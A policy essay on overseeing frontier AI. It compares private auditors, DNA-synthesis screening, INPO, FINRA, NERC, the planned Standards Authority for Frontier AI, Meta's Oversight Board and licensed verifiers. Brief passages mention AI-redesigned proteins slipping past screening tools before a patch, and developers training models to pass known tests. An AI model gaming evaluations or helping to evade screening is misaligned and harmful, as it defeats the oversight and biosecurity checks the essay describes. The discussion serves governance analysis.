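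They don't want a purely private system either. They say governments should set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and act against those whose work is negligent or misleading. The model is financial auditing, in which private accountancy firms check companies' accounts and public authorities set the rules. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards.

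Having governments do all the auditing would also concentrate power, since they will control regulation, enforcement and national security in any case. A single institution would then decide what the evidence was and what to do about it.

I put more weight on the point about power than on the one about expertise. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, private auditors with their own access could have given outsiders an independent assessment to judge that decision against. The expertise argument depends heavily on how much a government is willing to spend. Britain's institute, which has a large technical staff, shows that a government can hire when it is willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding problems before release, which developers then fixed. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and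 Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing, although not every author necessarily endorses every claim in the paper.

One objection to the proposal is that private auditors lack a democratic mandate. This matters little when an auditor checks a fact, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, but it matters more when the auditor decides what counts as safe enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria so that a company can't pick flattering ones. That is a sensible safeguard, but the required level of safety is a political choice, even when engineers make it. A public body should set that level, and auditors should be free to choose how to measure whether a developer has met it.

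Private auditors may also come to depend on the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that today's evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and cite Enron and Wirecard as cautionary examples from finance. Public accreditation helps only if an auditor fears losing it more than losing a client. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an outsider who disagrees with most laboratories today can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

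I worry most about the objection that private auditing gives governments an excuse not to develop their own expertise. In *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) show how tempting it could be to rely on private auditors. After 49 interviews with industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff, they propose that public-private partnerships set evaluation standards, private bodies do the audits, and courts and legislatures settle liability. They present this as a way to avoid more state bureaucracy. To prevent capture, they would rotate the partnerships' leadership so that no company dominated. They admit that the audit market doesn't exist yet and expect market forces to build it gradually.

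But somebody in government has to be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. The US aviation regulator gave up too much of that ability when it delegated checks to manufacturers. A government that hands auditing to others therefore still needs enough testers of its own to repeat a sample of private audits from scratch and to do all the work that involves classified information. I think Brundage and colleagues are right, provided the government has these testers. Without the testers, public oversight of auditors would mostly consist of processing the auditors' paperwork.

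### Twenty years of screening DNA orders

The makers of synthetic DNA have already been through a long argument about who should do what, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) gives its history. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. The supplier can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

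In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Congress responded to the general worry about synthetic viruses in 2004 with a law against synthesising smallpox virus. The law defined smallpox virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence, which arguably covered the harmless virus used to vaccinate against smallpox. DNA manufacturers feared that they might help commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

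The industry organised before the government did. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to avoid clumsy regulation, and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed. In 2009, rival groups disagreed over whether a human expert had to review suspicious orders or whether an automatic check against a list was enough. The automatic check was cheaper and less thorough, and its backers dropped it after criticism.

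That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members compare every order with databases of genetic sequences, and an expert reviews any match with a dangerous organism. Members also check who is buying, refuse orders they can't clear and keep records for eight years.

Eight days after IGSC's launch, the US health department published similar draft guidance, which it finalised in October 2010. Officials had chosen voluntary guidance partly because they could update it more easily than a law, but they did not replace it until October 2023. IGSC revised its protocol twice in that time. The EU's compute threshold was also designed to be easy to update, and it too was not revised promptly.

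IGSC could do nothing about suppliers that did not join. Expert review costs money while the price of DNA keeps falling, so a company that skipped screening could undercut one that did it. By 2024, large suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

IGSC membership did not guarantee effective screening either. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at MIT, reported that 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 IGSC members, were willing to provide disguised DNA from which a competent laboratory could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium called the study misleading, arguing that the suppliers knew the orders were linked to prominent MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. That is a fair defence of the customer checks, but it leaves open whether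 the same suppliers would have recognised the disguised DNA if a stranger had ordered it.

Non-profits supplied free screening software, which neither the consortium nor the government had. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security charity, and the World Economic Forum called for a shared international screening mechanism. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) launched in 2024 and now gives away open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism. A small supplier no longer has to build or buy its own software, but it still has to pay someone to review the matches. Adoption also depends on trust and on fitting the tool into very different institutions, according to *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*.

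IBBIS scientists also worked with Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other firms on an exercise, published in October 2025, which showed that proteins redesigned with AI could get past some screening tools. They then helped to develop a patch that flagged 97% of the malicious orders on a second attempt. Test methods should improve in roughly this way, with people who know the weaknesses working alongside people who can fix them.

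Government's distinctive role was supposed to be making screening compulsory, but it acted late and inconsistently. A framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers attested to their own screening, and a centre at Johns Hopkins University kept a list of those that had done so. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were supposed to produce technical specifications and stress tests, but President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, before they had delivered them. In May a new order withdrew the framework and required a replacement within 90 days. For more than a year, researchers were unsure which rules applied.

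The replacement finally appeared on 5 November 2026, and it divides the work more carefully. NIST writes the screening standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests the screening tools, partly by trying to fool them. The health department, with the agriculture department, publishes a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a tool NIST has verified, check their customers and report flagged orders.

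The penalties apply to the buyers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy still covers only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens receives none. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays two further objections. Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT researchers, warns that a terrorist could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them up. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies to new benchtop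 DNA printers but not to those already in laboratories. NIST's new duties are the most technical part of the scheme and also the least secure, because they are "subject to the availability of funding".

Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Mehta and Hopkins think this could plausibly reduce risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply in order to sell to Americans. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that big companies can absorb the costs more easily and may become entrenched. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic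 trials.

Each party did something the others couldn't, which is encouraging for AI. Companies wrote a workable protocol, non-profits and academics made a free tool and exposed weak spots, and only the government could put pressure on suppliers that had stayed out.

Voluntary self-regulation achieved quite a lot in the DNA industry, but I expect it to achieve less among AI companies. A DNA supplier screens other people's orders and loses one sale when it refuses, whereas an AI developer judges its own model and may lose a product it spent a year building if the model fails. Outsiders can also test a DNA supplier by placing an order, but they need the developer's cooperation to examine a frontier model thoroughly.

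### A committee that only coordinates

DNA screening lacked coordination for years, with competing industry codes, an idle government review and no agreed list of dangerous sequences. Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach had proposed a remedy for such problems in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), intended for fields including synthetic biology, AI and robotics.

The governance coordinating committee proposed by Marchant and Wallach would be a small body devoted to one technology. It would track what agencies, companies, standards bodies and campaigners were doing, and look for gaps and duplication. It would also bring the parties together and recommend who should take on a neglected task, but it would make no rules of its own. Marchant and Wallach compared it to the conductor of an orchestra. The attraction is speed, because nobody has to pass a law or merge existing agencies, and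 the committee can change its advice whenever the technology changes.

The need remains. Rosenbacke and colleagues count five initiatives in one month of 2026, including a call to slow frontier AI development, a company's code of conduct for its models and a strategy for Europe. Each had its own details to debate.

Yet the idea has been little used in the decade since. The pandemic forced the organisers of an international congress on AI governance, which Wallach helped to plan for Prague in 2020, to postpone it, but that explains only a small part of the lack of use. A committee without powers has to persuade busy people to attend and then to follow its advice. It also has no natural funder, because each party gains only a little from coordination. Campaigners will distrust the committee if companies pay for it, and other countries may distrust it if one government pays. Agencies may also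 see it as a rival.

Coordination that depends on volunteers can be slow, as the DNA companies' experience shows. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium grew out of their first consortium, IGSC, in 2024 to agree on which sequences are dangerous. Epstein and colleagues report that by mid-2026 it had published a roadmap but no standards or test sets. NIST now has much of that task and the authority to finish it.

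A coordinating committee for AI would be more likely to succeed if it had a secure budget and one publication that someone had to answer. It could publish a yearly list of oversight jobs that nobody is doing, and each agency named in it would have to reply in public. The British MPs' list of ten gaps is already close to this. By convention, the government responds to such reports within two months, whereas nobody would have to respond to Marchant and Wallach's committee.

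## Setting up a single standards body: models from nuclear power, finance and electricity

Marchant and Wallach's committee could advise an industry but not impose requirements on it. A stronger design is a single private body that writes safety standards for every company in an industry and checks whether each company meets them. When the industry runs or funds the body, lawyers call it a self-regulatory organisation. American nuclear operators, stockbrokers and electricity companies have had such bodies for decades, and three AI companies are now reportedly planning one.

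### INPO and the nuclear operators

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators at first made the same mistake. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure other plants learned about the incident.

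The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit in Atlanta. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose title refers to the operators' motive. The public would blame the whole industry for another meltdown, so every operator had a stake in how the worst one ran its reactors.

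INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. Roughly every two years, a team of fifteen to twenty people, some from INPO and others from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's written objectives. The company then replies with a list of corrections, which the next team checks. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

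INPO cannot fine anyone or shut a reactor, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Once a year the chief executives meet behind closed doors, and INPO's president shows them how each company's plants have scored. The executives have known each other for years, and few want to explain a poor score to the others. Rees describes those at the top of the list looking proud while those at the bottom squirm.

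The operators also face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees calls the NRC the gorilla in the closet. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed that backing. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then reported to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its senior management was at fault, and the president and chairman both left within months. INPO's diagnosis was probably better than the NRC's, but the company acted on it only once the plant was closed and losing money.

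### What nuclear safety data can and can't tell us

American reactors became much safer and more reliable after 1979. In 2010 James Ellis, then head of INPO, gave figures to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect something outside safe limits, and a typical plant went from about seven of these shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none by 2010. Over the same period, plants went from producing 63% of their maximum output to more than 91%, and workers' collective radiation dose fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

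It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also overhauled its rules after the accident, and engineers gained decades of experience with the same machines.

Later economic research points to a further cause. Many American states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, and utilities sold or spun off about half of the country's reactors. The new owners earned money only when a reactor was running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised reactors' output by about 10%, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. In 2014, Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety had suffered under the new owners, and on some measures it had improved. So commercial incentives unrelated to INPO improved some of the indicators that its supporters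 cite.

INPO's secrecy makes the question even harder to answer, because researchers who can't see the ratings can't test whether badly rated plants go on to have more trouble. INPO and the NRC also missed years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the plant with the early warning in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about fifteen centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a liner roughly a centimetre thick.

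The chemical industry offers a clearer comparison because only some companies joined its scheme. American manufacturers started Responsible Care in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster, with a code of good practice but no outside inspection at first and no real threat of expulsion. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing pollution more slowly than non-members. Rees's evidence about INPO, which comes largely from interviews, is persuasive about how peer pressure works, but the chemical study suggests that a shared code and reputation don't produce that pressure by themselves.

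### FINRA and the stockbrokers

Unlike INPO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has legal force. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

With few exceptions, a firm that wants to deal in securities with the public must join FINRA. Its brokers sit FINRA's exams. FINRA inspects the firm's books and uses computers to monitor trading. When FINRA finds a violation, its enforcement staff bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC must approve nearly all of FINRA's rules before they take effect.

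Expulsion is a severe penalty because firms must by law be members to do business. But critics say that FINRA uses its powers timidly against the firms that fund it, and Kahn (2026) collects several of their complaints in *A FINRA for AI?*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over small investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar penalty cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG works for securities litigators, so it isn't neutral, but it used public records that others can check.

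Those public records are one of FINRA's strengths. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used the data to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of that group found work in the industry again within a year. These figures are unflattering for FINRA, but nobody could produce equivalent ones for INPO.

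### NERC and the power grid

The rules for electricity companies were voluntary at first and later became compulsory. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, the companies founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which published standards for running the grid and relied on members to follow them.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault disabled the alarms in the control room of the local power company, FirstEnergy. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to punish it. Congress changed this in 2005, and the first compulsory standards took effect in 2007.

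A NERC standard now becomes law in four steps:

1. A team of industry experts drafts it.
2. Companies and other interested parties vote, with the votes weighted by sector, and two-thirds must approve.
3. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, adopts it.
4. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it or sends it back.

FERC can't rewrite a standard itself, but it can order NERC to deal with a particular problem. Regional organisations then audit the companies, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

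The speed of this process depends heavily on whether FERC sets a deadline. In April 2013 someone shot at a substation in California and knocked out 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security, and NERC delivered it on time. Requirements on cold weather took far longer. Freezing temperatures in 2011 shut down power plants across Texas, and federal investigators urged operators to protect their equipment, but NERC mostly relied on voluntary guidance. A worse freeze in February 2021 cut power to millions of Texans and killed more than 200 people. The first compulsory national requirements on cold weather took effect in April 2023.

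### Choosing between the three designs

| | INPO | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every US operator of commercial reactors | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Companies that own or run the main power grid, whether or not they are members |
| Funding | Members' dues | Members' fees, plus fines | A charge passed on to electricity users, in a budget FERC approves |
| Sanctions | Bad ratings, peer pressure, dearer insurance | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Fines and orders to correct faults |
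| Secrecy | Ratings and evaluations confidential | Much of the disciplinary record public | Many penalties public, cybersecurity cases confidential |
| Government control | None over INPO's standards; the NRC regulates plants separately | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | FERC approves standards and reviews penalties |

INPO is the most attractive precedent for AI because it expects excellence from plants, while government inspectors usually check only that they meet the minimum. It is also the hardest to copy. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching a company in Georgia how to run its reactor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. They all fear that one company's disaster will lead to regulation of them all, but they also fear falling a few months behind.

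Expelling a member is also harder for a body that has few of them. FINRA has thousands of member firms and loses little income if it expels one. A body with three or four large members would depend on each for a big part of its budget, and expelling one would leave a large share of frontier AI outside its reach.

Secrecy limits public scrutiny, but plant managers are frank with INPO because it doesn't publish what they tell it. A campaign group sued the NRC for reports that INPO had supplied about safety incidents, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them, since operators who feared publication might stop sharing. Confidentiality is even easier to defend for AI, where a report may describe how to get a model to help with a cyberattack. But that only justifies withholding the method, so an AI body could keep technical details confidential while publishing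 each developer's rating and giving a public regulator the whole file.

NERC's history is probably the best guide to what will happen if AI standards start out voluntary. Its rules in 2003 were mostly sensible, but power companies did not reliably follow them until that year's blackout led Congress to make them mandatory.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The current plans began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It proposed an American body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily,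 up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every quarter and dropping those that had become too easy. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. The time horizons METR measures now double every 3.6 months, so this is one of the few proposals whose schedule is close to the pace of the technology.

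The US government considered a version of the idea. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, 2026) reported that officials were discussing an independent regulator with industry input. Kahn adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan and that the SEC would have overseen the new body. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

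李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's later reporting. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, notes that Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

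OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to set up a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

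李 lists four intended jobs for SAFA: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and accrediting auditors. Demand for accredited auditors could grow quickly, because the companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September agreed to work with an independent external auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

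In September, members of the working group still disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some thought that CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, lacked the resources to do enough testing, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could be included later if their models became capable enough. The group had discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser. She would bring expertise, but SAFA would then be accrediting evaluators with advice from the founder of one.

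SAFA's biggest gap is enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that reports of the plan have not set out any enforcement powers. Expulsion from FINRA hurts because a broker can't trade without membership, but a developer expelled from SAFA could release its next model immediately. INPO had no legal powers, but it was backed by an insurer and the NRC, and SAFA has neither. The founders could partly fix this by contract, for example by each depositing money that an independent panel could confiscate, or by agreeing that negative findings would go straight to customers and governments. No such clause has been reported, and a company would have to be unusually confident in its safety record to sign one.

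Smaller rivals, by contrast, worry that SAFA will enforce its standards against them. Critics quoted by 李 fear that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. A standards body has been used against a small competitor before. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a new safety device for boilers. A vice-president of the dominant manufacturer also sat on the relevant committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes the boiler code. In 1971 he and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, even though it had not known about the scheme. SAFA would need strict rules on conflicts of interest from the start, partly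 to protect itself from similar liability.

Competition law could also limit SAFA's ability to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which Hassabis suggested a standards body might do. A court may treat a private agreement between three rivals to delay their products as a cartel, whatever their motives. Courts have given the stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor some protection from competition law because of the SEC's supervision, but a body without government oversight can't count on the same treatment.

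The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy specialists, raises a security problem that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. The paper also expresses doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. SAFA's founders have no obvious answer to that, although a board with foreign members would help.

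### Can a private body be independent without the state?

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that the lack of government control could be an advantage. He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. The president could therefore dismiss at will the people running a new AI regulator or a self-regulatory body that reported to the Treasury.

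Gadinis also argues that AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks, use committees to review releases, and let some outsiders test their models. But they can't provide an independent check that they followed their own procedures. He proposes a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify that each company meets it.

His precedent is accounting. In 1973 professional accountancy bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and the profession ran it for about 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. From 2001, board members had to leave their firms and work full-time, and a foundation they didn't control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation, but it doesn't write the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions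 now require the standards.

This is a good model for a board's internal design, and SAFA's founders should copy its full-time members and separate foundation. But the history supports Gadinis's argument less than he suggests. The club reformed because a government agency held something it wanted. Nobody has comparable leverage over SAFA, and for AI, 25 years is too long to wait for someone to find it.

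The reforms also did not make the accounting boards immune to political pressure. In October 2008, with European banks in trouble, the European Commission pressed the international board to let banks reclassify some of their falling assets. The board changed its rule within days, without its usual consultation. The American board loosened its own rules on valuing assets in April 2009, a few weeks after members of Congress had threatened to do so themselves. Both boards were formally independent and had far more standing than any AI body will have for years.

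Kahn quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who calls self-policing "not viable" because conflicts of interest are unavoidable. Stan reports that Bill Gates thinks self-policing isn't enough for AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wants a clear timetable for making them compulsory, with independent audits of compliance. According to 李's summary, a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

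Bengio's position seems the most sensible. Gadinis is right that a president who controls the regulator can misuse it, and the treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 gives some support to that fear. But a private board without state backing can only ask companies to comply. The better protection against presidential misuse is to split the powers. A private board would write the standard and publish its findings whether or not the White House agreed, and a public agency could act on those findings but not rewrite them.

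### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and gave it the power to overrule them. The board began to take cases in October 2020. The title of Suzanne Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast*, published by Just Security in September 2026, fits this design well. It refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens because he knew he would change his mind.

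Some of Meta's commitments to its Oversight Board constrain the company. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and later added $150 million, so it can't stop the board's salaries during an awkward case. It also promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. When the board also recommends a policy change, Meta has to reply publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to agree.

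The board has been willing to criticise Facebook. In May 2021 it upheld the company's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but said Facebook's own rules gave it no basis for making the suspension indefinite. Facebook then set a term of two years. Later that year journalists revealed that Facebook exempted many prominent users from its normal enforcement, and the board said publicly that the company had not been fully open with it about the programme.

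The limits of Meta's Oversight Board became plain in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without waiting for the board's view. These were among the largest policy changes since the board began. In April the board complained that Meta had acted hastily and had not shown that it had studied the effects on human rights, but the new policy was already in force.

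An AI developer could easily set up a board like Meta's, with a funded trust and binding rulings on particular questions. But Meta gave its board the final say only on individual posts, where losing costs the company almost nothing, and kept control of the rules and the product. The equivalent in AI would be a panel that could overturn a refusal to answer a user but had no say in whether to release the model. To matter for safety, a company-created board would need authority over at least one decision where losing would be expensive for the company. It would also need access to the company's records, so that it didn't have to rely on journalists for information.

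### What American law allows a private body to do

As long as SAFA remains voluntary, the US Constitution hardly limits it. Companies may agree to follow a private standard, subject to competition law. Constitutional difficulties start when government makes the standard compulsory, because the Constitution gives the power to make and enforce laws to public officials.

Two Supreme Court cases show the limits on a private body's power to regulate its industry. In 1936 the court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a revised coal law, under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. A private body may therefore help to govern an industry if it works under an agency that makes the final decision, as NERC does when it sets standards.

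FINRA has run into legal trouble over enforcement. In 2022 it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily blocked the expulsion. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't impose such a penalty on its own. They did not rule against FINRA's other powers, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

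Courts have disagreed most directly over horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The appeals court in New Orleans struck the scheme down in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but couldn't change them. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In July 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making but held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, because the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC got involved. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St Louis upheld the law.

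In June 2025 the Supreme Court set these rulings aside and told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission decides whether to accept the figure. The court approved the arrangement because the company only advises. The decision helped private bodies that supply expertise, but it left open how far a private body can go in punishing people.

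An executive order would not have been enough to give SAFA's federal counterpart binding authority. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but FERC has similar authority over NERC. Congress granted each agency this authority for a single industry, securities for the SEC and electricity for FERC, so a compulsory body for AI would almost certainly need a new statute.

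That statute could safely let a private body draft technical standards, provided an agency had to approve them and could amend them. The body could also test models and publish the results. Fines could take effect only after the agency had reviewed them, or at least had a chance to. In the final stage of Hassabis's plan, frontier models would have to pass the body's tests before entering the American market. That amounts to licensing, so the agency would have to decide for itself whether to admit each model. The agency would also have to order any emergency suspension, because otherwise a dangerous model could stay on the market while lawyers argued about whether a private board had the authority to suspend it.

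## Licensing several private verifiers instead of one body

If SAFA became slow or too friendly with its founders, no other organisation could replace it. An alternative is to have several private verifiers that compete for developers' business. Government would decide how safe AI systems must be, license verifiers to check whether systems meet that standard, and check the verifiers' work.

### Regulatory markets

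Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which builds on a paper they wrote in 2019. They think government agencies lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI, and that companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy. They therefore propose a market in regulation.

A legislature or agency sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies and non-profits apply for licences as private regulators by showing how their methods would achieve it. Every developer has to hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one and switch. The government monitors results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

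England and Wales regulate lawyers in a similar way. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, a public board oversees several approved regulators, and some law firms can choose between them.

For AI, this would let elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and private regulators decide how to test for it. But competition improves quality only if somebody can tell good regulators from bad ones. The worst harms from frontier AI are so rare that a lenient regulator's clients could look as safe as a strict one's for years. Developers, meanwhile, can easily see which regulator is cheapest, quickest and most likely to pass them.

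Most American proposals now use the term independent verification organisation (IVO). In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, the non-profit behind much of the campaign for IVOs, describes a model in which government sets outcome-based standards and licensed IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them. Fathom takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial stake in the market it wants to create.

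Hadfield and Clark would require developers to hire a regulator, whereas Fathom's model lets them opt in. A verified company gets a signal that customers trust and some protection if it is later sued, which Fathom calls "legal clarity". How much protection a company should get has been the most contentious part of the idea.

### What the law requires so far

| Measure | Status | Effect on developers |
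|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None; the state will designate IVOs that developers may hire |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | None directly; AI auditors must register with the state |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | None; ordered a study |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | None |
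| VET AI Act | Federal bill | None; would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for assessing AI |

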